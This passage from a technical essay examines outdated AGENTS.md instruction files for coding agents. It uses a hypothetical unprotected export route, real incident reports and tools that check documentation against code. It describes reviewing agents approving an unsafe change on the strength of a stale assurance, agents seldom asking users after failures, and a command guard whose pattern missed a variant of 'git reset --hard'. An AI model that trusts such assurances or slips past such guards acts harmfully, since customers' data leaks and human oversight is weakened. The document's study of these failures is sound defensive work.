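A second agent reviews the change, and its harness loads the same AGENTS.md. When the agent sees a handler that returns customer data without checking the login, it should search for the check. But AGENTS.md already contains an explanation for the missing check, so the agent might well accept it and approve the change. Even if the agent notices that the route is registered outside the group, it would have to open the file that attaches the login check to see why that matters, and that file isn't part of the change.

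A human reviewer then sees a short change that resembles existing code, with passing tests and a clean review. A reviewer who remembers the original design or has read AGENTS.md would probably also conclude that the middleware covers the route. The developer who wrote the first export is most likely to object. The change appears to have passed three separate checks, but all three may have relied on the same sentence in AGENTS.md.

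Unlike a dead path, the export works for everyone who is supposed to use it. The project's tests would also pass if they log in first, as tests of ordinary features usually do. A wrong convention for storing money can go unnoticed too, but it may eventually produce a total that doesn't add up. With the export, the first visible sign could be a data leak. The outdated line also adds no tool calls to a session, so the measure of interest that worked for the stale pyflow command would come out at zero.

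An outdated warning is less dangerous than an outdated assurance. Suppose the team has fixed the middleware so that it covers exports, but the file still contains a warning that it doesn't. An agent that relies on the warning will add a second login check, which is unnecessary but harmless. A team with little time should therefore check the file's assurances before its warnings, especially assurances that agents can leave something out.

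### Turning the statement into a test

The shop can replace its assurance with a test that requests every `/api` route without logging in. If the application uses Flask, a Python library for building websites, the test could look like this:

```python
import re
import pytest
from shop.web import create_app

PUBLIC = {"/api/login"}  # must work without a login
app = create_app()

def private_routes():
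    for rule in app.url_map.iter_rules():
        if rule.rule.startswith("/api/") and rule.rule not in PUBLIC:
            for method in sorted(rule.methods - {"HEAD", "OPTIONS"}):
                yield method, re.sub(r"<[^>]+>", "1", rule.rule)

@pytest.mark.parametrize("method, path", private_routes())
def test_rejects_requests_without_login(method, path):
    response = app.test_client().open(path, method=method)
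    assert response.status_code == 401
```

The test gets the list of routes from the application, so it covers a new route as soon as someone adds it. A list typed by hand would go out of date just as AGENTS.md did. Where an address contains a variable, such as an order number, the test fills in a 1. It requires the response code 401, which means the user isn't logged in. If the test accepted any error, an unprotected route could pass by returning "not found" when there is no order number 1.

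For `/api/export/orders`, the application would return the file with code 200, and the test would fail. If the team ran its tests on every proposed change, it would learn of the problem before the first export went live, even if no reviewer noticed it.

The test has some limits:

- It checks only that a login is required. A logged-in customer might still be able to download other customers' orders.
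- It can't find routes that a separate program serves.
- A request to an unprotected route really runs the handler, which might delete something, so the test needs a throwaway database.
- If the team renames `/api` to `/v2`, the list of routes will be empty. By default, pytest then skips the test without reporting a failure, so the team should set it to treat an empty list as an error.

The line in AGENTS.md can then become a rule that names the test:

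```
Every `/api` route must reject requests without a login.
`tests/test_api_login.py` checks this. Run it after adding
or changing a route.
```

This version no longer tells agents that they can omit the check. If someone adds an unprotected route, the rule is still correct, and the failing test shows which route breaks it.

Some security statements are hard to test this way, such as a promise that the logs never contain customers' addresses. For these, Liu and Gao's results support using a separate check rather than a general instruction to be skeptical. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances by 18 points at first, but by only 8 points on new functions, which was not significant. Having the model check each claim in a separate call, and then showing it which claims the code contradicted, raised the rate from 54% to 66% on 300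 new pairs. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large and not significant.

Leaving out all assurances did not solve the problem either, because it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true. A team could apply the same idea by starting a session whose only task is to find and quote the code behind each security statement in AGENTS.md. Nobody has tested this on instruction files, and the agent would have to search a whole repository instead of a single function.

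## Incident reports and session logs from working teams

The unprotected export route is an invented case, but outdated documents have also misled people and agents in real work. In March 2026, Amazon acknowledged that one of its engineers had followed wrong advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated wiki. Two smaller reports describe agents that followed outdated text themselves. These cases don't show how often the problem occurs. Logs of real sessions cover far more work and show how agents use documents, but not whether the documents were correct.

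### The Amazon incident

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, including a six-hour outage on March 5 that kept customers from checking out or seeing prices, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Users sent the tracking site Downdetector more than 22,000 reports of what seems to be the same outage, which Amazon attributed to "a software code deployment" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). On March 10, Amazon's retail technology teams discussed the outages at their weekly operations meeting.

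Amazon published a statement that week to correct what it called inaccuracies in the Financial Times's reporting. Its account differs from the internal documents that the Financial Times and CNBC described:

| Subject | Amazon's statement | Internal documents, as the press described them |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | One recent incident involved an AI tool, and its cause was "unrelated to AI" | A draft briefing named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter |
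| Approval rules | No new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools | An email announced that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers |
| Safeguards | Amazon has updated its internal guidance | Safeguards for generative AI were not fully established, and Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in critical parts of the site |

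According to the Financial Times, which saw both versions of the briefing, someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The deletion could have corrected a mistake or hidden an embarrassment, and no public information shows which.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to about the role of AI. Amazon's statement covers about a week of outages, while the draft covered several months. Amazon also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, but a change can be AI-assisted without including any, for example if an engineer asks a tool for advice and then makes the change by hand. The accounts do contradict each other on the approval rules.

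Amazon blames the scale of the wiki incident on its own systems, which let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. This is compatible with the outdated wiki having led to the error in the first place. But the statement leaves out most of what one would need to judge the wiki's part in it:

- **The outage.** Amazon doesn't identify which incident it was. The headline of Roytburg's article connects the advice to the website crashing, but the statement doesn't connect it to the six-hour outage or to any other.
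- **The text.** Amazon doesn't reveal what the wiki said or how long it had been out of date. The word "inferred" suggests that the tool may have drawn a conclusion that the wiki never stated.
- **The tool.** The statement on Amazon's site refers to "an AI tool", whereas Roytburg quotes it as "an agent". Amazon may have changed the wording after publication.
- **The engineer.** It isn't clear whether the engineer knew where the advice came from, or whether someone reading the wiki directly would have made the same mistake.

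The last of these matters most for deciding how much the AI tool contributed. If the wiki explicitly contained the wrong advice, the tool only repeated it, but if the wiki was just outdated and the tool supplied the rest of the advice, a human reader might have done better.

### What carries over from a wiki to an instruction file

A harness loads an instruction file such as AGENTS.md into every session, whereas an agent has to find a wiki page before it can be misled by it. The page then arrives as tool output, which ranks below instructions. A wiki also sits outside the code repository, so nobody can correct it in the same commit that changes the code. In Ghimire and Damian's survey, people made most of their corrections to stale paths in commits that also changed code, so wikis may well go out of date more easily than instruction files.

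The problem of readers losing sight of the source does carry over. Someone who opens an old wiki page can usually see who last edited it and when, and may become suspicious. An AI tool can turn the same page into a fluent answer with no date. An instruction file is even easier to overlook, because the agent doesn't have to open it, and in the experiments by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents rarely mentioned it as the source of an outdated path.

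Some teams now depend on this arrangement for urgent decisions. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team behind Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The team regards its years of runbooks (instructions for handling known problems), alarm wikis and incident notes as "already an investment in agent context". In one case, the agent produced a diagnosis within 14 minutes of an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. The on-call engineer then had to read the brief and decide what to do.

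Somarouthu points out that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information, which makes them safe and reversible. That is true of their direct effects, but a misleading runbook can still shape the agent's recommendation, and an engineer who has just been woken has little time to check the documents behind it.

### Two cases in which agents followed the text themselves

The clearest first-hand report comes from CircleCI, a company whose service builds and tests software automatically. In *Agents will find your docs. Have you checked if they're still right?*, Yohannan (2026) describes reviewing the company's setup guides in October 2026, when Claude sent her to a web page that didn't exist. Claude was following an agent skill from a CircleCI plugin that she had installed for other work and forgotten. The skill's instructions were for users to create an organization in the browser, although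 CircleCI's command-line program could already list her organizations and create new ones.

Yohannan then compared three ways to set up the same project: the command-line program alone, the program in a Claude Code session without the plugin, and a session with the plugin. She had expected the skill to help, but the session with the plugin did worse than the program alone. Claude gave no warning that its instructions might be outdated.

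She noticed the error because she writes CircleCI's documentation and didn't recognize the address. A new customer might have assumed the site was down. She can't tell whether the address once worked or an agent invented it when writing the skill, so this may not be a stale instruction.

CircleCI has since fixed the skill, but Yohannan notes that by default neither the user nor the agent learns that an installed skill is out of date, so some customers may still have the old version. A correction to AGENTS.md reaches developers more reliably because it comes with the code.

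The other report, *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026), is a case study of a single project, a multiplayer simulation of 108,000 lines. Vasilopoulos, whose background is mainly in chemistry, built it in 70 days of part-time work, and Claude Code wrote all the code. To keep the agents consistent, he maintained about 26,000 lines of text for them, nearly a quarter as much as the code. This text included a 660-line file that loaded in every session, descriptions of 19 specialized agents, and 34 documents that agents could consult about parts of the program.

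On at least two occasions, outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent refactors (reorganizations of existing code). In the case Vasilopoulos describes, he had moved the characters' statistics from stored fields to a system that computes them, but the combat document still referred to the old fields. An agent that relied on the document calculated damage through the deprecated code. The result looked correct, and the mistake appeared only in testing. He caught each error in the session where it arose, but had to diagnose it by hand.

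The combat error was harder to notice than the dead link at CircleCI because the agent's code looked valid. When a refactor leaves the old code in place, as this one seems to have done, an agent that follows an outdated document gets no error message to show that the document is wrong.

These errors occurred although Vasilopoulos took unusual care with his documents. He normally had the agent update them in the same session as the code, which took about five minutes, and he reviewed all of them biweekly. In total he spent one to two hours a week on maintenance, and he still calls outdated specifications the main way his system failed. (He also wrote a script that warns when code changes without its document.)

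The documents may still have been worth the work. Agents referred to the document about saving games in 74 sessions, and Vasilopoulos reports no bugs related to saving in that time. He had no comparable project without the documents, so the tests, the model or his own supervision could also explain the lack of bugs.

### What the cases can establish

One well-described case is enough to prove that something can happen. The combat document shows that an agent can follow outdated text and write code that runs but is wrong, during ordinary development where nobody planted the error. The cases also include combinations that experimenters might not think to test, such as a forgotten plugin that contradicts a program in the same session.

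These reports and logs can't show how often outdated instruction files cause errors. Vasilopoulos reports "at least" two incidents in the 283 sessions he recorded, which would be 0.7% if there were exactly two, but he could count only errors that someone noticed. Every error reported here was found because someone knew the system well, a test failed or customers could see an outage. If an outdated line led an agent to leave out a login check and nobody exploited the gap, there would be no incident to report.

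The people behind these reports also have a stake in how the failures are explained. Amazon sells AI tools, so it had reason to play down their role, and its explanation does that by blaming a wiki and an engineer. Vasilopoulos has less reason to exaggerate because he is describing failures of a system he recommends, though he also offers a tool that addresses them.

None of the three reports shows whether the outcome would have been different if the text had been correct. A team that keeps its session logs could test this by restoring the repository to its state before the incident, correcting the outdated line, and giving the agent the same task several times. If the error disappeared with the corrected line and returned with the old one, the line would be the likely cause. Mehtiyev and colleagues tested their three lines this way, and the test would probably cost little compared with the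 outage.

### How agents use documents in real sessions

Logs avoid part of the selection problem because they also include sessions in which nothing went wrong. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, analyzed 557 sessions that developers had contributed to a public collection. A program extracted 94,813 actions, such as opening a file or running a test, of which 3,033 involved documentation. Instruction files were the most used kind:

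| Kind of document | All uses | Reads and searches | Edits and new files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files, including skills | 1,074 (35.4%) | 545 | 526 |
| Agents' own working notes | 760 (25.1%) | 382 | 367 |
| Tasks and requirements | 301 (9.9%) | 129 | 170 |
| READMEs | 197 (6.5%) | 89 | 107 |
| API references (how to call a piece of software) | 40 (1.3%) | 37 | 3 |

The count leaves out the copy of AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the harness loads at the start, so agents are exposed to instruction files even more than the table shows. The shares are approximate because a language model sorted the ambiguous files and nobody checked its labels.

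Nearly half of the uses of instruction files were edits or new files. No agent edited one in the bug fixes that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied, but real users sometimes ask for a change to the file itself. The logs don't record the purpose of each edit, so it's unclear how many of the 526 corrected an outdated line and how many just added a rule.

When something failed, agents seldom turned to documentation. Gao and Chen identified 2,034 failures, meaning a failed test, a failed build or a tool error, and recorded what the agent did next:

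| First response to a failure | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Read code | 631 (31.0%) |
| Tried the same action again | 404 (19.9%) |
| No recovery step soon afterwards | 318 (15.6%) |
| Edited a file directly | 312 (15.3%) |
| Searched the code | 251 (12.3%) |
| Read documentation | 109 (5.4%) |
| Asked the user | 9 (0.4%) |

If the document caused the failure, the agent is right to go to the code. But an agent that never returns to the document is less likely to notice that it needs correcting. Agents asked users only nine questions in more than 2,000 failures, so the people in charge will rarely hear about the problem through such questions.

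Agents were also less likely to run a test soon after reading documentation. They did so within the next three actions 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% after other actions. The odds were still about 61% lower after the researchers adjusted for the stage of the task, the length of the session and the type of agent. However, an agent that has just read the instructions will often need more than three actions to open source files and write some code before it has anything to test, so the finding doesn't mean that those sessions had less testing overall.

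Gao and Chen observed no case in which an agent explicitly checked code against documentation, but their method could easily miss one. If an agent opened AGENTS.md, then opened a source file and noticed that the two disagreed, the log would contain only the two reads, because the comparison would happen in the model's reasoning. Claude Code can evidently make the comparison, since it nearly always reported such conflicts in Xu and Wu's experiment. The logs do suggest that agents rarely make it a separate step, such as a search done only to confirm a line in the instruction file.

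The same study examined 33,097 pull requests by agents. Of those that changed code, 37% also changed documentation. When the two changes came in separate commits, the code came first 82.5% of the time. This order is harmless if the agent finishes both before anyone merges the work, but a session that ends early is more likely to leave the documentation outdated than the code.

The developers chose to share their session logs, and 87% of the full collection comes from one family of agents. Companies with private code may use documents differently.

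### People who rely on documents, and on agents

Outdated documentation misled programmers long before coding agents existed. According to Gao and Chen's summary of older research, developers relied more on the code and on colleagues than on documents, and were selective about documents that might be out of date. This caution gave them some protection, which they lose if an agent reads the documents for them and doesn't flag what may be outdated.

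The most specific evidence concerns code comments. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research. In one early study, researchers found 62 bug reports about outdated or confusing comments in FreeBSD. They also built a tool, iComment, that found 60 contradictions between comments and code in Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache. Two outdated comments in Mozilla had already led to new bugs.

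In 33 of those 60 contradictions, the comment was right and the code had a bug. The other 27 were bad comments. The tool checked only comments about locks and function calls, which often state rules that the code must obey, so the split may not apply to descriptions of folders or commands. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the code is correct whenever the two disagree.

Another study in the review found that 97% of comment changes were made in the same revision as the related code change, so a comment that a programmer forgets to update then may stay wrong for a long time. Stale paths in instruction files follow a similar pattern, though less strongly.

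In eight Apache projects, Radmanesh and colleagues also compared commits that introduced a bug with commits that didn't, using GPT-3.5 to judge whether the comments on changed functions still matched the code. For changes over the previous seven days, they report that the odds of a bug were about 1.5 times as high where a comment was outdated, though the published totals give a ratio of 1.42. Over 14 days, the ratio fell to 1.14.

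This doesn't prove that anyone was misled. The model compared each comment with the code as the later commit left it, so a single hasty change could have both introduced the bug and made the comment outdated. The Mozilla bugs are better evidence of cause, but there are only two.

Researchers have only recently begun to study developers who rely on an agent's account of the code. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. One passed 112 of 136 tests but scored zero for understanding, and explained, "I didn't really look at any files." Another passed only 31 tests but could explain the work well.

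Even the four developers who did well on both measures had source code open for only 1.5% of the session on average. They spent about a quarter of the session watching the agent, and they also tested the application themselves. Testing can reveal a feature that doesn't work, but not a wrong convention or a calculation that uses deprecated code. The study had ten participants, which is too few to generalize to other developers.

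*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who had an agent write code for a website with people who wrote the code themselves with help from a chatbot. The agent users did better on the first task but worse on questions testing how well they understood their code. They still preferred the agent. An agent's explanations may not make up for this weaker understanding, since *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents can also struggle to understand code.

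Neither user study was designed to test what happens when the agent's information is outdated. But a developer who rarely opens the code would have little reason to doubt an answer that the agent took from an outdated line in AGENTS.md.

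## Tools that check the files against the code

Agents rarely check an instruction file against the code on their own, and developers who seldom open the code are unlikely to do so either. Several groups have therefore built programs that do. The simplest look for paths and names that the file mentions but the code doesn't contain. Others compare the text with the code using a language model, compile rules into tests, or watch for code changes that may have made a description false. These tools find many real errors, but researchers have tried most of them only on READMEs, documentation of single functions, or artificial projects. None can determine whether the file or the code should change.

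### Checking that paths and names exist

An existence check extracts the paths from AGENTS.md and looks for each one in the repository, without a language model. It can run on every proposed change, so that a developer who has just moved a folder learns that a listed path no longer exists. It can also run when the harness loads the file, as Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest, to warn the agent before it uses a wrong path.

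The main drawback is false alarms. Ghimire and Damian confirmed 42% of the alarms they sampled, and Treude and Baltes confirmed 64% of DOCER's. Someone who reads 100 alarms could expect roughly this:

| | Missing paths (Ghimire and Damian) | Vanished names (Treude and Baltes) |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 42 | 64 |
| False alarms | 58 | 24 |
| Unclear | 0 | 12 |

In Ghimire and Damian's survey, projects with any alarms had two or three on average, and about one of those was real. A maintainer could put the false ones on a list of exceptions and not see them again.

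A check that reports only the paths removed by the current change should be right more than nine times in ten, because nearly all alarms about paths that had once existed were correct in Ghimire and Damian's sample. It would miss paths that were wrong from the start, which are more than half of the errors, so a team would also need to go through the noisier list whenever someone adds paths to the file.

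Programs can check counts in the same way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a file of 35 rules whose header still gave the number as 29. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, tested a check for this kind of error in a personal repository of text files and scripts, which three agent tools edited every day. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to add a new skill, which made the skill counts in other files wrong. Without the check, it left at least one old count in place in all three runs. When the check was on, it rejected the commit and printed the affected lines and the correct number, and the agent fixed every count in both completed runs. Five runs are weak evidence (*p* = 0.10), but the check is simple enough to make the result believable.

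In the same repository, each new check stopped the error it was written for, but a different kind of outdated statement turned up within one to nine days. Wrong counts turned up after a check was added for files that have to change together, and references to retired scripts turned up after a check was added for counts.

### Comparing documentation and code with a language model

An existence check passes a name that is still in the code but no longer means what the text says. Linux developers renamed a field from `mmap` to `mmap_prepare`, but a guide for driver authors still gave the old name. A search for `mmap` would have found many matches because a common memory operation has the same name.

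Baek, Krampf and Pradel (2026), in *READU*, present a tool that caught this error. It examines each commit in five steps:

1. **Filter.** A commit that edits documentation always goes on to the next step. For any other commit, a language model reads the changes and discards the commit if it is unlikely to have made the documentation wrong.
2. **Internal check.** An agent searches the repository for documentation about the changed code and compares the two.
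3. **External check.** Another agent tests facts outside the repository, such as whether a download link works.
4. **Judgement.** A model removes duplicates, speculation and errors that are older than the commit.
5. **Repair.** An agent writes a patch for each remaining alarm.

Baek and colleagues ran READU on 1,000 recent commits from each of six popular projects. It raised 325 alarms, of which 244 (75%) were right. Detection cost less than a cent per commit on average, or about 16 cents for each real error. OpenAI's general review tool, running on the same model, found 64 errors, and DOCER found none. (DOCER probably did so badly because it had to find errors that one particular commit had introduced, and few commits remove the last use of a name that the documentation mentions.)

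Of the 81 false alarms, 32 were plausible errors that predated the commit, which a maintainer might still want to know about. Precision also varied by project, from 82% for AutoGPT to 21% for React, whose documentation has many intentionally incomplete examples. READU identifies documentation by file name, and its pattern doesn't match an AGENTS.md in the top folder. Adding the name would be easy, but nobody has tested how well the tool would then perform.

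Baek and colleagues didn't measure how many errors READU missed, but Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did so for a simpler method, a monthly audit in which an agent compares the documentation with the files and their history. A single run with Sonnet 5.5 found about half of 47 known stale statements, and three runs together found 64%. In every run, at least 93% of the findings were correct. The nine runs, which used three models, together missed 12 of the 47. The real detection rate may be lower, because 22 of the 47 came from an earlier audit of the same kind.

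The audit's success depended on the type of error. These are the results for some of the errors that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi planted, with all nine runs combined:

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Wrong schedule for an automatic job | 27 of 27 |
| Old name for something renamed | 25 of 27 |
| Path that doesn't exist | 43 of 54 |
| Wrong count | 26 of 36 |
| Wrong description of what a script does | 6 of 18 |

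The models missed a fifth of the dead paths, while an ordinary program would catch every dead path it had extracted. It therefore makes sense to check paths and counts with ordinary programs and descriptions of behaviour with a model. Models are weakest at checking these descriptions, but simple programs can't check them at all.

A model also needs to be told what doesn't count as an error. *DocPrism* reports that when models were simply asked for inconsistencies between functions and their documentation, they flagged 82% to 97% of the functions, largely because documentation leaves out details. The paper's tool has the model label each finding as a contradiction, an unfulfilled promise or an omission, then drops the omissions. That reduced the share of flagged functions to 17%, with a precision of 63%. An instruction file leaves out nearly everything about the code, so a checker for it would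 need a similar filter.

### Generating tests from the documentation

*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) relies on running the code rather than on a model's judgment. One of its examples is `startsWithAny`, a function in Apache's Commons Lang library. The documentation said the function ignored capitalization, but the code was case-sensitive.

CASCADE has a model write tests from the documentation alone, such as one that expects "HELLO World!" to start with "hell". That test fails on the real code. The documentation or the code could be wrong, or the model may have written a bad test. To find out, the model writes a new version of the function from the documentation, and CASCADE runs the tests again. It reports a mismatch only if at least one test that failed on the real code passes on the new version, and every test that passed on the real code still passes.

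On 71 functions with wrong documentation and 71 with correct documentation, CASCADE raised 17 alarms, and 15 were right (88%). It found only 21% of the errors. When the researchers used nine correct functions for every wrong one, the precision fell to 39%. The tool had not become any worse at its job, but there was far more correct text that could set off a false alarm. If *w* is the share of statements that are wrong, *r* the share of wrong statements that the tool flags, and *f* the share of correct ones that it flags, then

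precision = *rw* / (*rw* + *f*(1 − *w*))

For CASCADE, *r* is 0.21 and *f* is about 0.038. With *w* at 10%, the formula gives 38%, close to the measured value. With *w* at 2%, roughly the error rate for paths in instruction files, it gives 10%, so nine in ten alarms would be false.

This is a good reason to check the text that a change could have affected instead of the whole file each time. READU's filter raised the share of commits with a known documentation error from 4.5% of the original 6,000 to 14% of those that got through.

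In nine real projects where CASCADE found errors, 30 of its 74 alarms were correct. Kiecker and colleagues considered 13 of these serious enough to report, and 10 have since been fixed. The method suits statements about what a function does, which are uncommon in instruction files. It could handle the online shop's line "Return `None` when a lookup finds nothing", for example.

### Compiling rules into programs

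The tools so far check the text against the code. *ContextCov* presents one that works in the opposite direction, checking the agent's work against the text:

1. **Extraction.** The tool splits the instruction file into separate lines and keeps the headings above each one. If "Use pytest" stands under "Backend" and "Testing", it applies only to backend tests. A model then rewrites each line as a rule that makes sense on its own.
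2. **Routing.** A model sorts the rules into four groups, for commands, code patterns, the structure of folders and imports, and design principles that need judgement.
3. **Generation.** A coding agent writes a short Python program for each rule in the first three groups and review criteria for each design principle. Developers can read and edit the results.
4. **Enforcement.** A wrapper intercepts commands such as `npm` and blocks those that a rule forbids. Other programs examine the code and its imports. For design principles, a model reviews the change but can only issue a warning.

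In a trial with GPT-5.2 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, 88.3% of the final patches broke no rule when the agent used the tool, compared with 67.0% when it had only the instruction file and 50.3% when a second model reviewed its work. Agents also solved slightly more tasks with the tool (57.3%) than with the file alone (53.0%).

The compliance figures overstate the tool's effect, because the checks that gave the agent feedback also produced the final score. When the reviewing model did the scoring, it gave the highest scores to the patches it had helped to correct. The rise in solved tasks is better evidence, because the benchmark's own tests measured it.

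None of this shows that the rules were right. Suppose the shop's file still bans `requests`, although the team has gone back to using it. ContextCov would reject correct new code until the agent switched to `httpx`. An agent that only reads the stale line might report the conflict, as Claude Code usually did in the experiments on conventions, but a check that blocks the change pushes the agent to comply. The paper argues that blocking is useful here because developers then have to correct either the agent or the file. That works if a developer sees the blocked change, but an agent working alone can just comply, and the stale rule then shapes more and more of the code. The trial didn't test this, because the researchers generated the instruction files from each project's current documentation and settings.

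The tool also applies unclear rules strictly. If a file says "Use pnpm", the tool blocks `npm`, `yarn` and `bun` everywhere, even if the author meant the rule for only one folder. Blocking commands by their text is also error-prone. A guard in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository stopped a harmless edit that merely quoted a forbidden command, and its pattern didn't cover `git reset --hard` with an extra option after `git`.

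A team can expose many wrong rules by running the same checks on its existing code before accepting them. *ContextCov* calls these checks "instruction tests". In the trial's 12 projects, the generated checks flagged 5,435 possible violations in existing code, and human reviewers judged 83% of a sample to be correct. That suggests the code broke rules taken from the projects' documentation and settings in about 4,500 places.

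The dependency rules that Ghimire and Damian confirmed were already broken when written would also have failed such a test on the first day. Some rules that the code obeys would fail too, because the generated check doesn't match the rule, so someone has to review the results. If the violations are real, the team can correct the rule, fix the code, or keep the rule as a target. If it keeps the rule as a target, it can record the existing violations and have the check fail only on new ones. The Go project with 107 forbidden imports could then adopt its rule immediately without blocking all work.

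### Warnings from the version history

Some descriptions are too vague for any of these checks, but a program can still detect that the code behind them has changed. Vasilopoulos, whose agents had been misled by an outdated combat document, wrote a script that does this at the start of each session. The script reads the recent Git commits and looks up the changed files in a map that links each part of the program to its source files. If the code for a part has changed and its document hasn't, the script adds a warning to the session.

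The script reads neither the document nor the code, so it works for any kind of description but can't distinguish a redesign from a corrected typo. Vasilopoulos doesn't report how often its warnings were right. In the READU data, fewer than 5% of commits were known to have made the documentation wrong, so most warnings of this sort would probably be false. The script could also miss outdated documents, since an edit to an unrelated paragraph would presumably silence the warning. The map needs upkeep too. Vasilopoulos once found that an entire subsystem had no document, which leaves a script like this with nothing to compare.

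Prefect, which makes software for running data workflows, uses a language model to check its agent instructions against code changes. The company keeps AGENTS.md files in several folders of its main repository, as Streed describes in *Your Repo Has New Contributors (Whether You Like It or Not)*. A skill for Claude Code examines the changes on a branch and checks whether the files and patterns named in the guidance still exist, whether the guidance adds anything beyond what is in the code, and whether its rules still hold. An automated workflow runs the skill and opens a pull request with the updates. Starting from the code changes is sensible because it limits how much the model has to read. Streed gives no results and describes the checker as new and likely to have rough edges.

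### Tying a claim to the content it rests on

*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) makes the warning much more precise by storing each claim with a hash of the exact content used to verify it. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice it changes whenever the text does.

Their example is a file, `rates.py`, with a table of two rates, 0.10 for ordinary customers and 0.80 for VIPs. An agent verifies that the program computes both prices correctly and stores two claims, each tied to its own entry in the table. Later, a new version of the file arrives. For each claim there are three possible outcomes:

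- **Unaffected.** The entry is the same as before, so the claim still holds.
- **Affected.** The entry has changed, say from 0.80 to 0.75, so someone has to verify the price again.
- **Unprovable.** The entry has changed, but the new value wasn't delivered, so nobody can check the claim. The program keeps the last verified value, and the record shows that it is no longer certain.

If the hash covered the whole file, a change to either rate would flag both claims. In the test projects, hashing whole files flagged about 88 of 96 claims, although only about 17 needed attention.

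Hsu and colleagues tested the method on seven generated projects. After an update, an agent had to sort the 96 claims into the three outcomes. The table gives the median F1 score, which combines precision with the share of problem claims found and runs from 0 to 1:

| What the agent had from earlier work | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims tied to hashes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Notes in ordinary prose | 0.27 | 0.97 |
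| Nothing | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The hashes helped Haiku in all seven projects. Sonnet could usually work out the answer without them, and its results with and without them did not differ significantly. The projects were unusually easy to analyse, so real code might be harder for both the unaided model and the method.

The method works only if the hash covers everything a claim depends on, which is hard to ensure for some claims. The shop's instruction file said that the middleware checks the login on every `/api` route. The unprotected export route was registered outside the file that attaches the middleware, so a hash of that file would stay the same and the false claim would count as unaffected. A claim about every route depends partly on code that nobody has written yet, so the test that requests each route without a login checks it better.

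### A ten-line file, line by line

The table uses the online shop's AGENTS.md as an example of how far checking can go. It lists the file's nine lines, slightly shortened, and adds a tenth that contains a count. The checks are suggestions, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Line | Check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the invoice tests with `pytest tests/invoices` | Run the command in a clean copy, and fail if it finds no tests | Invoice tests kept in another folder |
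| 2. Database queries live in `shop/storage/` | Confirm that the folder exists, and search for imports of the database library elsewhere | Queries that don't import the library directly |
| 3. To add a payment provider, copy `example.py` and list the new file in `registry.py` | Follow the steps by script in a temporary copy, and confirm that the shop offers the new provider | Steps needed only for a real provider, such as access keys |
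| 4. Return `None` when a lookup finds nothing | Call each lookup with an unknown number | Lookups missing from the test's list, and whether the team still wants the rule |
| 5. `shop/core/` must not import from `shop/web/` | Read the import statements | Dependencies loaded while the program runs |
| 6. Do not import `requests`; use `httpx` | Read the import statements | Whether the team still wants the ban |
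| 7. The gateway checks every login token | Request every route without a login | Whether a logged-in customer can see other people's data |
| 8. Run the tests before you commit | None, as the line doesn't describe the code | |
| 9. Ask before you add a new dependency | None, for the same reason | |
| 10. The shop supports six payment providers | Count the entries in `registry.py` | Entries for providers that no longer work |

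A team can still enforce lines 8 and 9. A hook can run the tests before each commit, and the hosting site can require a person's approval for any change to the list of dependencies. Line 10 is probably best deleted, since an agent can count the providers itself.

One short test covers both dependency rules:

```python
import ast
from pathlib import Path

RULES = [("shop/core", "shop.web"), ("shop", "requests")]

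def imported(path):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(path.read_text())):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            yield from (item.name for item in node.names)
        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom) and node.module:
            yield from (f"{node.module}.{item.name}" for item in node.names)

def test_dependency_rules():
    broken = [f"{path} imports {name}"
              for folder, banned in RULES
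              for path in Path(folder).rglob("*.py")
              for name in imported(path)
              if f"{name}.".startswith(f"{banned}.")]
    assert not broken, "\n".join(broken)
```

The test lists every file that breaks a rule and the import that breaks it. It doesn't handle relative imports such as `from ..web import session`, so a team that uses them would have to extend it or use an existing import linter. The test can also become outdated. If someone renames `shop/core/`, it may find no files there and pass, much as the outdated pyflow command ran no tests and seemed to succeed. The team can prevent this by adding a line that fails if a listed folder doesn't exist.

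### Which side is right

A failed check shows that the file and the code disagree, but not which of them to change. When the file names a path that doesn't exist, the file is nearly always the one to change. For most other lines it is less clear. *DocPrism* argues that nobody can tell from a mismatch alone, and that a tool that corrects the documentation automatically assumes the documentation is wrong.

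In some cases the error is in the code. Kiecker and colleagues found an example in Bogus, a C# library that generates artificial data. The documentation of one function promised a random number between any two limits, but the function crashed when the lower limit was very high. Changing the documentation to match the code would have presented the bug as intended behavior. Streed makes the same point about a rule that forbids importing from an internal folder when three modules do so: "either the rule or the code needs to change".

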